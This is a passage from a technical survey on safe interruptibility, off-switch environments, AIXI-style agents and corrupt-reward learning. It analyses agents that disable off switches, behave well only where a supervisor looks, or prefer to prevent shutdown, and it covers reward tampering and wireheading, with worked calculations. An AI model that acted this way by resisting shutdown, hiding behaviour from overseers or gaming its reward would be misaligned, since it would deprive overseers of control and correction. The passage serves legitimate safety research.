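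The intended behaviour, choosing reality and completing the task in both places, would average 1.8. The evolution strategy scores higher by behaving well only where the supervisor looks, though it needed orders of magnitude more training data to learn this. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable despite their low reward, because they exploit the reward function openly, so the supervisor can see that it is flawed.

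That is an advantage only while somebody is watching and ready to repair the reward. Learning as if there were no supervisor does not make an agent hide its behaviour, but it does not improve that behaviour either. If the supervisor left, these agents would actually exploit the flaw and collect the reward of 3.

### The off switch and the whisky

Two small grid environments by Leike and colleagues show that ignoring modifications to its actions can be right for an agent in one setting and wrong in another. In both, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

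In the off-switch environment, the agent must go through a corridor to reach the goal, and it has a 50% chance of being stopped there for the rest of the episode. A button off the direct route disables the off-switch. An agent that maximises reward makes the detour to press the button. The designers want the agent to leave the button alone and walk straight down the corridor, even though it will then fail in half of its episodes.

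In the whisky environment, a flask stands on the way to a pot of gold. Drinking from it gives the agent 5 points, but afterwards the agent moves at random 90% of the time and takes far longer to reach the gold. The designers want the agent to walk around the flask. Q-learning values the state after drinking as if the agent could still take the best action at every step, so drinking appears to add 5 points without delaying the agent. Sarsa's estimates include the random moves, so drinking appears to lose more reward than it gains.

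Langlois and Everitt ran their four algorithms on slightly altered versions of both environments. They made the whisky grid smaller, and they biased the random moves away from the goal so that the whisky would still be harmful despite the shorter distance.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
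| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm did what the designers wanted in both environments. Virtual Sarsa's result on the off switch was also less steady than the table suggests, because individual training runs moved back and forth between strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to a fixed learning rate.

The two environments pose the same problem to the algorithm, since in each the executed action differs from the chosen one. People want different behavior in each, so a designer has to build that difference into the training. For Q-learning, one way to do this is to choose which action the software logs. If the software logs the executed action, the algorithm treats the intervention as a modification of its action and learns as if it would not recur. If the software logs the chosen action, the algorithm treats the intervention as part of how the environment responds and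 learns to plan around it. Q-learning would therefore behave properly in both environments if the designer logged the executed action for the off switch and the chosen action for the drunken stumbling.

Langlois and Everitt point out a limit of the method. An intervention can count as part of the environment only if the one thing about the policy it depends on is what the agent would do in the current state. The supervisor with the simulator violates this condition, because the outcome in reality depends on what the policy would do in the simulator. The software must also be able to tell the interventions apart. A worn motor and a supervisor's brake can both turn "go forward" into "stand still", and a designer would want the robot to plan around the motor but not the brake.

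Some overrides fit neither treatment. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that people switch off for an hour every night at 2 a.m. The robot shouldn't resist, but it should first put down whatever it is carrying. If it learned as if the shutdown would never come, it would not prepare. If it learned to treat the shutdown as part of the task, it might prepare, but it could also look for a way to avoid being switched off. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that this case may need a completely different solution.

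### Tests with neural networks

The proofs above concern algorithms that store a separate estimate for every state and action. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead, so the guarantees no longer apply directly. Leike and colleagues tested two such methods on the off switch. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, was indifferent to the interruptions. A2C, an on-policy method that adjusts its policy directly using a learned value estimate, learned to press the button.

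Rainbow's result depended on two details of the implementation. Leike and colleagues had to change the code so that it learned from the action forced on the agent instead of the one it had proposed. They also turned off Rainbow's usual multi-step returns, in which the target adds up the rewards received over several steps before it uses an estimate. With three-step returns, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. This shows that the modified actions were affecting its estimates through the added rewards, and overrides could do the same. A standard Q-learning package may therefore not be safely interruptible, because it may learn from the proposed action, use multi-step returns, or both.

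Policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, are harder to classify. Langlois and Everitt tested a basic one, REINFORCE, on a task with three actions that gave rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The environment tended to execute whichever actions the policy made least likely. The evolution strategy adapted by putting most of its probability on the worst action, and averaged 0.55. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa always chose the best action and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices between the two better actions and averaged −0.54, which matches neither pattern. Langlois and Everitt left an exact account of its behaviour to later work.

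*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies software filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, both in training and in use. A designer can place the filter in the environment, so that the algorithm learns only what followed from the action it chose, or in the policy, so that the algorithm also works out how the safe action depends on the chosen one. This resembles the choice between environment and action modification, but Markgraf and colleagues prove that these two designs have the same optimal values under mild assumptions. Both designs optimize the policy for a world with the filter rather than one without it, which is sensible if the filter is permanent.

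The designs do differ in how easily the agent learns. If the highest safe speed is 10, then choosing 12 and choosing 15 both lead to 10 and to the same reward, so the agent can't learn from the reward that 12 was closer. In the experiments, this hurt learning more when the filter was in the policy, although with suitable corrections that design could match or outperform the other. A common correction, used mostly when the filter is in the environment, subtracts reward in proportion to the distance between the chosen and executed actions. This teaches the agent to avoid triggering the filter, which is harmless if acting safely is the only way to do so. With a human supervisor, the same penalty would also give the agent an incentive to disable the button or stay out of sight.

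Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, apply the interruption operator and a partially observable version of the modified-action MDP to simulated drones. They train with PPO, a policy-gradient method in which an actor picks actions and a critic estimates values. During an override, the actor still proposes actions, but the drone does not carry them out. Conrad and colleagues therefore drop the reward-based part of the actor's update on those steps, so that the results of someone else's flying don't count for or against the actions the actor proposed.

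This removes only part of the override's influence. The critic still learns from everything that happened, so its estimates include the effect of overrides, as Empirical Sarsa's do. An action taken just before an override still gets credit for what came after it. The experiment can't show whether a drone trained this way would learn to evade a supervisor, because the training overrides came at random times and the drone could not make them less likely.

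Conrad and colleagues test how well the drone flies once it has control again. The drone has to cross a 20-metre square among ten moving obstacles. It has incomplete information about where they are, so its network keeps a running memory to fill the gaps. The researchers flew each scenario twice, with and without an override. With a standard network, 15% of the pairs had a collision after the override that did not occur in the undisturbed flight, and in 23% the drone failed a mission that it completed without the override. These counts exclude collisions during the override and in the first 15 steps after it, so they don't just reflect the supervisor handing back control at a bad moment.

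The drone's memory caused part of the problem. When the experimenters copied the memory from an overridden flight into an undisturbed one at the same point, collisions rose by 4.6%, although the drone's position had not changed. Wiping the memory after each override made the results worse because it also erased its information about the traffic. Networks did better when they received a signal marking each override and the action they had proposed, with collision rates of 4 to 6% and 7 to 14% of missions lost. The experiment used a simplified two-dimensional simulation, few training runs and only one human operator.

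Orseau and Armstrong's results for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume that the agent sees the full state, so its next decision doesn't depend on how it reached that state. But if a drone relies on memory, an override leaves it with a record of flight that its own policy would not have produced. It can then fly badly for a while, even if its training has taught it nothing false about the value of its actions.

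## Does this separation hold for a universal agent?

A universal agent depends on memory even more than the drone does. It treats its whole history as its current situation, so every override stays in the record and the agent is never in the same situation twice. The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa rely on repeated visits to a finite set of states, so they don't apply to a universal agent.

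### Why it doesn't matter who acted

A Bayesian agent reweights its candidate environments after every step. Write h for the history before the step, a for the action in the record, and e for the observation and reward that follow. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write the probability of a history as a product of two factors, one for the policy behind the actions and one for the environment's responses. For a single step, Bayes' rule then gives

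w(ν | h, a, e) = w(ν | h) · P(a | h) · ν(e | h, a) / Σ w(ν′ | h) · P(a | h) · ν′(e | h, a)

Here P(a | h) is the probability of a as the executed action after h. Without overrides it is π(a | h), and with them it is the blend of the agent's policy and the human's that the interruption operator produces. In both cases it is the same for every candidate environment, so it cancels:

w(ν | h, a, e) = w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a)

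This is the same update as for an agent that nobody overrides.

This result requires two conditions. The record must contain the executed action, because ν(e | h, a) describes what follows from that action. The decision to override must also depend only on what the agent has observed. If an overseer reacts to a car that the robot can't see, P(a | h) depends on the probability of a car. That probability differs between candidates, so the factor no longer cancels.

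Suppose the robot chooses to carry a box 20 times, and a person stops it ten times. Under candidate A, carrying always gives a reward of 1. Under candidate B, it gives 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Both candidates predict a reward of 0 for stopping, and they start with equal weights. If the log lists executed actions, it contains ten carries with a reward of 1 and ten stops with a reward of 0. The ten carries have probability 1 under A and (½)¹⁰ under B, so A's weight becomes 1,024 times B's. If the log wrongly lists chosen actions, it contains 20 carries with an average reward of 0.5. The first reward of 0 reduces A's weight to zero, and no later evidence can restore it. The agent then settles on a mean reward of 0.5 for carrying, when the true reward is 1.

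An agent with a correct posterior could still expect overrides when it plans. AIXI does not, because it values an action by assuming that it will make the best choice at every later step. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a dualist, meaning that it models itself as acting on the world from outside, with a policy that nothing in the world can overwrite. They treat this as a shortcoming in an agent that would have to run on a physical computer, but it is useful for overrides because AIXI has no hypothesis in which somebody else picks its next action. AIXI has hypotheses in which its actions stop working after a signal from the operator, but a log of executed actions does not support them, because every action in the log had its usual effect.

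Overrides also expose a gap in some definitions of AIXI. If AIXI is defined only as the policy with the highest value from the start, its behaviour is undefined after actions it would never take, and an override can execute such an action. Kim and Lee avoid this by requiring AIXI to take the best action after any history. A designer could instead have the agent ignore the executed actions and recompute what it would have chosen. The agent would then treat overrides as quirks of the environment and plan around them.

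### Why AIXI fails the guarantee

Safe interruptibility has to hold for every initiation function, including one that never triggers an override. An agent can therefore be safely interruptible only if it would come to act optimally without overrides. This property, called asymptotic optimality, has a strong and a weak form, as does safe interruptibility.

AIXI isn't even weakly asymptotically optimal. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) recounts that Orseau proved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) adds that Bayesian agents can fail in this way even when they consider only finitely many deterministic environments and give each a positive weight.

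For example, suppose the warehouse robot gives equal weight to two hypotheses. In one, the yard is as described before, and going out to carry boxes is worth 9. In the other, the robot sinks into mud at the gate and never earns anything again. Going out is worth ½ × 9 + ½ × 0 = 4.5, and sorting is worth 6, so the robot sorts. The robot learns nothing about the mud by sorting, so the weights never change. If there is no mud, the robot falls 3 short of the optimal value at every step.

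Overrides don't cause this failure, and one could even cure it. If an operator drove the robot out once and it delivered a box, that would rule out the mud hypothesis, and the robot would carry boxes from then on. AIXI is also good at learning from other people's actions. Kim and Lee cite a 2002 result by Hutter that if any policy can become optimal on a history that another policy generates, AIXI becomes optimal on it too.

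Researchers disagree about whether agents should be asymptotically optimal. Cohen, Carpenter Catt and Hutter prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) that, under an assumption about the true environment, an agent with this guarantee ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. If the mud is real, the robot is right to stay indoors, but Orseau and Armstrong's definition still requires an agent that keeps exploring.

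### An agent that never stops exploring

Orseau and Armstrong therefore use an agent designed by Lattimore and Hutter, which they call π^L. It has a numbered list of all deterministic computable environments, in which the history and the action fully determine each response. The agent finds the first environment on the list that fits everything it has seen and follows the best policy for that environment. At each step t, with probability 1/t, it also starts an exploration burst, during which it acts at random for log t steps.

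The bursts are necessary because some rewards appear only after a long run of unrewarded actions. Suppose a gate opens only after 20 pushes in a row. If the agent explored one step at a time with probability 1/t, the chance of 20 exploratory steps in a row would shrink as 1/t²⁰, and it might never open the gate.

Orseau and Armstrong have the agent start exploration bursts more often, with a probability that shrinks as 1/√t. This gives about 1,000 bursts in the first million steps, compared with about 14 under the original rule. With more exploration, the stop button can become reliable sooner. The original rate would require θ = 1 − 1/log(log t), so the button would still fail on 38% of presses at the millionth step. The new rate allows θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1), which cuts this to 7%. The agent also keeps the same model between bursts, which simplifies the proof.

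Their Theorem 18 states that this agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense in every deterministic computable environment. The proof first shows that the agent eventually settles on one model. New evidence can only move the agent down the list, and never past the true environment, because the true environment never contradicts the record. This again requires the log to contain executed actions. If it contained chosen actions instead, a single override could make the agent permanently discard the true environment. The final model is denoted μ̄ and its best policy π̄. The model may be false, as long as the agent never sees anything that contradicts it.

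The average gap between π^L and the optimal policy is then the sum of two gaps, one between π^L and π̄ and one between π̄ and the optimal policy.

Once the model has settled, π^L differs from π̄ only during bursts. A burst lowers the agent's value while it lasts and in the steps shortly before it, but discounting makes its effect on earlier steps negligible. By step t there have been about √t bursts, and the proof allows t^(1/8) affected steps before each one. That gives roughly t^(5/8) affected steps, so the fraction of steps affected shrinks to zero as t grows.

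For the gap between π̄ and the optimal policy, the proof argues by contradiction. Suppose π̄ falls short of the optimal policy by more than ε on some fixed share of steps. Then μ̄ either overestimates the value of π̄ or underestimates the value of the optimal policy. Following the policy that μ̄ misjudges would produce an observation that contradicts μ̄ within τ steps, where τ depends only on ε and γ. With m actions available, the chance that a random burst does this is at least about

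(1/√t) · (1/log t)^τ · (1/m)^τ

These factors are the probabilities of starting a burst, of avoiding an override for τ steps in a row, and of picking the right action each time. For large enough t, (log t)^τ is smaller than t^(1/4), so their product shrinks no faster than t^(−3/4). Its sum over all the steps where π̄ falls short grows without limit. With probability 1, the agent therefore eventually performs the sequence and discards μ̄, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled on μ̄.

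### How much the theorem guarantees

The theorem gives no bound on how long any of this takes. With γ = 0.9, two actions and a shortfall of 1 (the highest possible value is 10), τ is 29. If the logarithms are natural, no burst lasts that long until about step 4 trillion. If the operator presses the button at every step, (log t)²⁹ stays below t^(1/4) only after more than 10³³⁰ steps. The agent may do well much sooner in an easy environment.

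The proof covers only deterministic environments, so it excludes the warehouse if the rain is truly random. With probability 1, a random sequence of wet and dry days eventually contradicts every environment on the list, so the agent never settles on a model and the proof fails at its first step. For settings without overrides, Leike constructs an agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) achieves the strong form for an agent that has a bounded planning horizon and explores more when it expects to learn more. Extending either result to overrides would need a new proof, because an override can cut exploration short.

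The guarantee also covers only the average gap. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the strong form is impossible in their setting for any computable discount function. Their proof is about deterministic policies, as Kim and Lee point out, so it does not apply to the 2019 agent, which chooses some actions at random.

No one can build π^L either, because no program can find the first consistent environment on the list. Lattimore and Hutter show that every deterministic computable policy fails even the weak test, because for each such policy some computable environment gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent departs from the policy.

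### Can a planner still want to stay on?

Orseau and Armstrong offer their theorem as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. But the class of computable environments includes some with off switches, and an agent that learns what a switch does could still prefer to stay on.

Suppose the robot is carrying boxes in the yard, and at each step there is a 5% chance that someone shuts it down for good. If the shutdown is part of the environment, carrying boxes is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 6.9. The robot could instead spend one step disabling the switch, with the same risk during that step, and then carry boxes forever. That is worth 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 = 8.55, so it disables the switch.

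Orseau and Armstrong would reply that an override should act through the agent's policy, so that the record shows only that the robot stopped. When it plans, the robot assumes that it will choose its own later actions, so carrying boxes is worth the full 10. Disabling the switch wastes a step and is worth 9, so the robot leaves the switch alone even if it knows everything about how it works.

The reply fails if someone removes the battery, because then no action in the record explains why the rewards stopped. Theorem 18 does not cover that case, and a planner that foresees the removal has the same reason to prevent it as in the first calculation.

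Indifference to the switch doesn't make the agent protect it either. The robot might drive over the switch if that were the shortest way to the boxes, or break it during random exploration. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead gives the agent separate utility terms for deferring to humans and preserving access to the switch, and ranks both above the task reward. This gives the agent a reason to keep the switch working, but the designers must specify those terms correctly.

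### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI ignores future overrides because it assumes that it will make the best choice at every later step. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) replaces this assumption with a prediction of the agent's own behavior. Its agent, Self-AIXI, has the usual mixture ξ over environments and a second mixture, ζ, over the policies it might be following. After each action, it multiplies the weight of every candidate policy by the probability that policy gave the action. It then picks the action with the highest value, assuming that it will behave as ζ predicts afterwards.

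Catt and colleagues analyse Self-AIXI without overrides, so the following is an inference from their definitions. The environment weights should stay correct, because Self-AIXI updates them as AIXI does. The policy weights are more vulnerable, because Self-AIXI updates them using the actions themselves as evidence. Suppose a person brings the robot in on half of its steps in the yard, and the log lists executed actions. ζ will come to predict that the robot goes indoors by its own choice half the time. The robot will then value going outside at about 5.2 again, less than the 6 for sorting, even if it knows the exact reward for every action. As in ordinary Sarsa, the override affects the estimate through the prediction of the next action.

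Safe Sarsa suggests a fix, which is to log both actions and update ξ with the executed one and ζ with the chosen one. The estimate for going outside would then return to 9. But this would need a new convergence proof, because the existing one assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy generated the history.

The original proof has problems even without overrides. Kim and Lee say it relies on unjustified assumptions, which they replace by adding random exploration. Their error bound requires the agent to take each action with at least some fixed probability. An override that almost never fails pushes that probability towards zero, so the bound probably wouldn't hold as θ approaches 1.

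Self-AIXI's candidate policies must also include its own. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* meet this requirement with reflective oracles, which are idealised devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that can consult the same device. If people override the agent and the log lists executed actions, the candidates would presumably have to include the blend of its policy and theirs.

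Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, has no model of the environment. For each action, it predicts the total discounted reward over a fixed number of steps, and it usually takes the action with the highest prediction. They prove that AIQI comes within any chosen margin of optimal, provided its hypotheses include the true distribution of those totals. The guarantee can fail if another policy generates the data, because AIQI then learns the value of acting under that policy. With overrides, it would presumably learn the value of the blended policy, as Sarsa does. It would be harder to fix than Sarsa, because its totals already include the rewards received during overrides and it has no next-action term to replace.

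Wyeth and Hutter study a variant called joint AIXI, which uses a single set of hypotheses to predict both its actions and the environment's responses. The probability of the action no longer cancels, so an override can change what the agent believes about the environment. Suppose a robot gives equal weight to two hypotheses. In one, it stops in the rain 10% of the time and each box gives a reward of 1. In the other, it stops 90% of the time and each box gives a reward of 0. If a person stops the robot once in the rain, the weights become 1 to 9, and the expected reward for a box falls from 0.5 to 0.1, although the robot has learned nothing about boxes. AIXI would keep its estimate at 0.5. Self-AIXI would too, because its prior treats the policy and the environment as independent.

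Wyeth and Hutter prove that some sequences of actions can stop joint AIXI from learning even an environment that just copies each action back. Those sequences are uncomputable and chosen to defeat the agent, so a human operator is unlikely to produce one. When they rescale the agent's predictions so that the probabilities sum to 1, the agent learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever the sequence of actions, including actions a person imposes. Overrides could therefore mislead this version about such an environment for a while, but its predictions of what follows the executed actions would eventually become correct.

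## Why can a Bayesian agent be misled by corrupted rewards?

An agent can learn to predict every reward it will receive and still pursue the wrong goal if the reward signal is wrong. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can lose almost all of the reward its designers care about even if it is more cautious and treats the signal as fallible evidence about what they want.

### Rewards that pass through a faulty channel

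Their model, the corrupt reward MDP or CRMDP, is an ordinary MDP with one extra part. A true reward function R gives each state a reward between 0 and 1. A corruption function C then turns the true reward of each state into the reward the agent observes:

R̂(s) = C_s(R(s))

Everitt and colleagues also imagine a house robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower. C_s leaves the reward unchanged in states where the sensor works, but in the shower it turns every true reward into an observed reward of 1.

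The agent always knows which state it is in and what reward it observes, but it never sees the true reward. It also doesn't know which CRMDP it is in, only that the CRMDP belongs to some class of possibilities.

Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with a policy that knows the environment. Write G_t(μ, π) for the total true reward that policy π expects to collect in t steps in the CRMDP μ. Then

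Reg(μ, π, t) = max G_t(μ, π′) − G_t(μ, π)

where the maximum is over all policies π′. The worst-case regret of a policy is its largest regret in any CRMDP in the class. Dividing by t gives the loss per step, or time-averaged regret, which can't exceed 1. If the shower is truly worth 0 and the best room in the house is worth 0.9, a robot that stays in the shower has a time-averaged regret of 0.9.

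### An override as a corrupted reward

Everitt and colleagues don't discuss overrides, so applying their model to one is an interpretation.

Suppose the warehouse robot also shelves fragile goods in a narrow aisle, and its designers value each step there at 0.8. A nervous attendant presses stop every time the robot places an item, and the software logs a reward of 0 for any step that ends in a stop. The item is already on the shelf, so the step was worth 0.8, but in this aisle the corruption function turns that into 0. By contrast, the 0 logged when rain interrupted the robot in the yard was accurate.

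If the robot takes the log at face value, it goes back to sorting, which is worth 0.6, and loses 0.2 per step.

The model assumes that the corruption function depends only on the state and never changes, which fits this attendant because she always does the same thing in the same place. A real attendant may grow calmer with time or step in only on some visits, so that the same aisle gives 0.8 on one visit and 0 on the next. We could split the aisle into two states, one with a calm attendant and one with a nervous one, but the robot would then have to know which state it is in. Everitt and colleagues list hidden states and changing corruption functions among their open questions.

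Later work separates corruption that the agent causes from other corruption. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses "reward tampering" for cases where the agent improperly influences the process that produces its reward. Reward corruption is broader and includes unintended reward from any cause. The attendant's zeros are corruption without tampering, since the robot did not cause them. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) proposes a related model for tampering, the Corrupt Feedback MDP, in which the agent can corrupt the source of its feedback, including a human supervisor.

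### Why no agent can cope with arbitrary corruption

If the agent knows nothing about the corruption, it cannot rule out any true reward function or corruption function. Everitt and colleagues prove that any policy's worst-case regret is then at least half that of the worst policy. They call this a No Free Lunch theorem, after similar results about optimisation.

The proof pairs each CRMDP μ with a mirror image μ⁻. The mirror image has the same states, actions and transitions, but its reward and corruption functions are

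R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s)

C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x)

The best states in μ are therefore the worst in μ⁻. The mirrored corruption function flips each reward back before corrupting it, so the agent observes the same reward in both:

C⁻_s(R⁻(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s))

No observation can distinguish μ from μ⁻, so a policy behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at every step, so if it collects a total true reward of G in μ over t steps, it collects t − G in μ⁻.

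Now write M and m for the highest and lowest totals that any policy can collect in μ. The policy that collects m in μ collects t − m in μ⁻, which is the highest possible total there. The regrets of our policy are therefore

in μ: M − G

in μ⁻: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

These add up to M − m, so at least one is at least half of M − m. M − m is also the regret of the worst possible policy in μ. Choosing the μ where this gap is largest completes the proof.

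For example, suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 for sorting and 0 for shelving. In one possible world, both readings are true. In another, both are corrupted, and sorting is worth 0 while shelving is worth 1. A robot that always sorts has a regret of 0 per step in the first world and 1 in the second. A robot that tosses a coin to choose at each step has an average regret of ½ per step in both. Learning can't improve on that worst case, because the robot observes the same rewards in both worlds.

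Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising. If any corruption is possible, the observed reward has no connection to the true reward, so an agent can learn only if its designers assume something about the corruption. A natural assumption, that the observed reward is always close to the true reward, is false in all of their examples and also in the aisle, where the log shows 0 instead of 0.8.

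### Assumptions that make the problem easier

They assume instead that corruption is limited to a few states. The designers may have made some states safe, such as the laboratory where they built the agent, and rewards observed in safe states are always true. The other states are risky, and at most q of them are corrupt. The agent knows q but not which states are corrupt.

They also assume that the environment is easy, in three respects:

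- The agent can get from any state to any other, so it can never fall into a trap.
- It can stay in any state for as long as it likes.
- High rewards are common. For every number δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ. At least half of them, for example, are worth ½ or more.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks rarely let an agent stay in any state it chooses. They include the assumption partly because it strengthens a negative result, since an agent's failure in an easy environment can't be explained by the environment's difficulty. The assumption about high rewards excludes a hopeless case in which only one state is good and its observed reward is 0.

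They then compare two Bayesian agents. Both start with a prior that gives every CRMDP in the class some weight.

The RL agent maximises expected observed reward. Everitt and colleagues note that ordinary Q-learning converges to this agent's policy, at least in simple settings.

The CR agent maximises expected true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence, so it stays out of the shower if it concludes that the reading there is false. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had proposed a similar agent, which infers the true utility function from its reward signal. The hope was that an agent whose goal concerned the state of the world rather than the signal would have no reason to wirehead, which means seizing control of its own reward signal.

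One might expect the CR agent to do well under such favourable assumptions. Everitt and colleagues prove in their Theorem 16 that it need not. For any number n of risky states, with n at least 2, there is a class of CRMDPs that satisfies all the assumptions and in which both agents have a worst-case time-averaged regret of

1 − 1/n

The lowest true reward in this class is 1/n and the highest is 1, so no policy could do worse. With 100 risky states, both agents can lose 0.99 per step. (Everitt and colleagues give the formula in their shorter conference version with the total number of states in place of n, which comes to the same thing if no state is safe.)

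### A worked example with four states

Suppose the robot can work at four stations, A to D, and can move from any station to any other in one step. It knows that at most two stations are corrupt. It tries all four and observes rewards of ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. The table shows three of the worlds that would produce these observations.

| Station | Observed reward | True reward if no station is corrupt | True reward if A and D are corrupt | True reward if A and C are corrupt |
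|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ¼ | ¼ | 1 | 1 |
| B | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| C | ¾ | ¾ | ¾ | ¼ |
| D | 1 | 1 | ¼ | 1 |

The RL agent stays at D, where the observed reward is highest. If A and D are corrupt, it gets a true reward of ¼ per step when it could get 1 at A, so its regret is ¾. This matches the formula, since 1 − 1/4 = ¾.

The CR agent's choice depends on its prior. Suppose it gives 90% of its weight to the world with no corruption and almost all the rest to the world where A and D are corrupt. The expected true reward at D is then

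0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × ¼ = 0.925

which is more than the ¾ it expects at C. It therefore stays at D and has the same regret as the RL agent if A and D are corrupt.

Giving corruption more prior weight doesn't solve the problem. If we reverse the weights, the agent expects 0.925 at A and stays there. It then loses ¾ per step if nothing is corrupt.

If the agent splits its weight evenly between these two worlds, it expects 0.625 at both A and D, so it chooses C. C is worth ¾ in both worlds, so the agent loses only ¼. But the class also includes the world where A and C are corrupt. The agent observes the same rewards there, so it makes the same choice, and its regret is again ¾.

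The general proof works the same way. Once the agent has tried every state, it settles on the one with the highest expected true reward. If that state has the lowest observed reward, the proof uses the world with no corruption, where the agent has settled on the worst state. Otherwise, the proof uses a world where the chosen state is truly worth 1/n and the state with the lowest observed reward is truly worth 1. This world has only two corrupt states and produces the same observations.

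The proof requires that, in at least one CRMDP in the class, the CR agent strictly prefers one state to all the others after trying every state. Almost all priors meet this requirement, but a very uniform prior might leave two or more states tied for best.

In the override example, A could be the aisle where the attendant keeps pressing stop. The lowest reward in this class is ¼, so the log would record ¼ for each stop instead of 0. D would be a station where another fault makes the observed reward too high.

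### Why it doesn't help to treat reward as evidence

All three worlds in the table predict the same observations with certainty, so Bayes' rule doesn't change their relative weights. An agent that starts with odds of 9 to 1 against corruption still has those odds after visiting D a thousand times.

A single trip outside would have corrected the robot that expected mud at the gate, but this robot has already visited every station and has no experiments left to try.

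Everitt and colleagues trace the problem to what they call self-observation, in which the agent learns about a state's reward only when it is in that state, through a signal that may be corrupt. If the signal is too high, nothing the agent observes in other states contradicts it. Decoupled feedback can provide a check because it gives the agent information about the reward of a state other than the one it is in.

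If the robot can't check its reward readings, its prior determines how it interprets them. Suppose it gives probability p to the hypothesis that the aisle is worth 0.8 but the stops hide this, and 1 − p to the hypothesis that the aisle is worth 0. Its expected true reward in the aisle is 0.8p. Sorting is worth 0.6, so the robot chooses the aisle only if p is above ¾. Both hypotheses predict a logged reward of 0 after every visit, so further stops don't change p. A robot with p = 0.7 will sort forever, however long the attendant keeps pressing the button.

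A model of why the attendant presses the button could help, because it might predict different behaviour in an aisle worth 0.8 than in one worth 0. The CRMDP has no such model, because its only feedback is the reward.

### What the theorem does not show

Theorem 16 is a worst-case result. Everitt and colleagues deliberately constructed a class of CRMDPs in which both agents fail. With stronger assumptions about the corruption, an agent may be able to detect it.

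Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), for example, assume in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* that true rewards vary smoothly, so that the rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between them. They also assume that corrupt states violate this rule more than any honest state does. Their algorithm ranks the states by how badly they violate the rule, then marks them as corrupt, worst first, until the rest obey it. Under these assumptions, it finds exactly the corrupt states. The agent then replaces each corrupt reward with the lowest value that the honest states allow. If some optimal policy avoids all the corrupt states, the agent learns an optimal policy.

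Mancuso and colleagues tested their detection step on a five-by-five grid where the true reward rises from 6 to 10 towards a goal. Two corners had a true reward of 6 but an observed reward of 11. A standard algorithm went straight to one of these corners and collected a true reward of 48 per episode, while the best policy collects 64. With the detection step, the same algorithm reached 64. It needed about 57,000 episodes, compared with 31,000 for an agent that saw the true rewards, although the researchers warn that these counts are noisy. It also reached 64 on a second grid where corrupt cells blocked the best route, a case their guarantee doesn't cover.

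This method might detect the attendant's zeros if the neighbouring aisles were all worth about 0.8, because one aisle at 0 would stand out. It would be less reliable if attendants stopped the robot throughout a wing of the warehouse. The low readings would then be similar to one another, and only those at the edge of the wing would differ sharply from their neighbours.

Theorem 16 also requires that at least two states might be corrupt, because the proof raises one true reward and lowers another. If the robot with four stations knew that at most one was corrupt, it could be sure that D was worth 1. If D alone were corrupt and worth less, no station would be worth more than ¾, which would violate the assumption about high rewards.

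This matters for overrides because a stop that logs 0 can only make a state look worse. If the robot knew that every error lowered the observed reward, it could go to the station with the highest observed reward and be sure of getting at least that much. It might miss something better, as it does when it sorts for 0.6 and avoids an aisle worth 0.8, but it could not mistake a bad station for the best one. A loss of ¾ at D requires a reading that is too high. Overrides can also lead to such readings, as at the kerb, where deleting the stopped episodes made crossing seem worth 1 when its true average was 0.5.

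The CR agent has the lowest expected regret of any policy when we average over its own prior, so the theorem does not show that a Bayesian agent with a good prior does badly on average. Suppose that nine warehouses in ten have no corruption and that in the tenth, A and D are corrupt. A robot with that prior goes to D everywhere. Its regret per step is zero in the nine warehouses and ¾ in the tenth, for an average of only 0.075. The theorem is a minor concern for a designer with good independent reasons for a prior, but a serious problem for one who hopes that the reward data will eventually correct a bad prior.

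### Quantilisation

An agent that can't find out which states are corrupt can still avoid relying on a single state. If the robot in the four-station example picks a station at random, its average true reward is 0.625 both in the world with no corruption and in the world where A and D are corrupt, so its expected regret is 0.375 in each. That is half the regret the CR agent can have, but the random robot has it even when nothing is corrupt.

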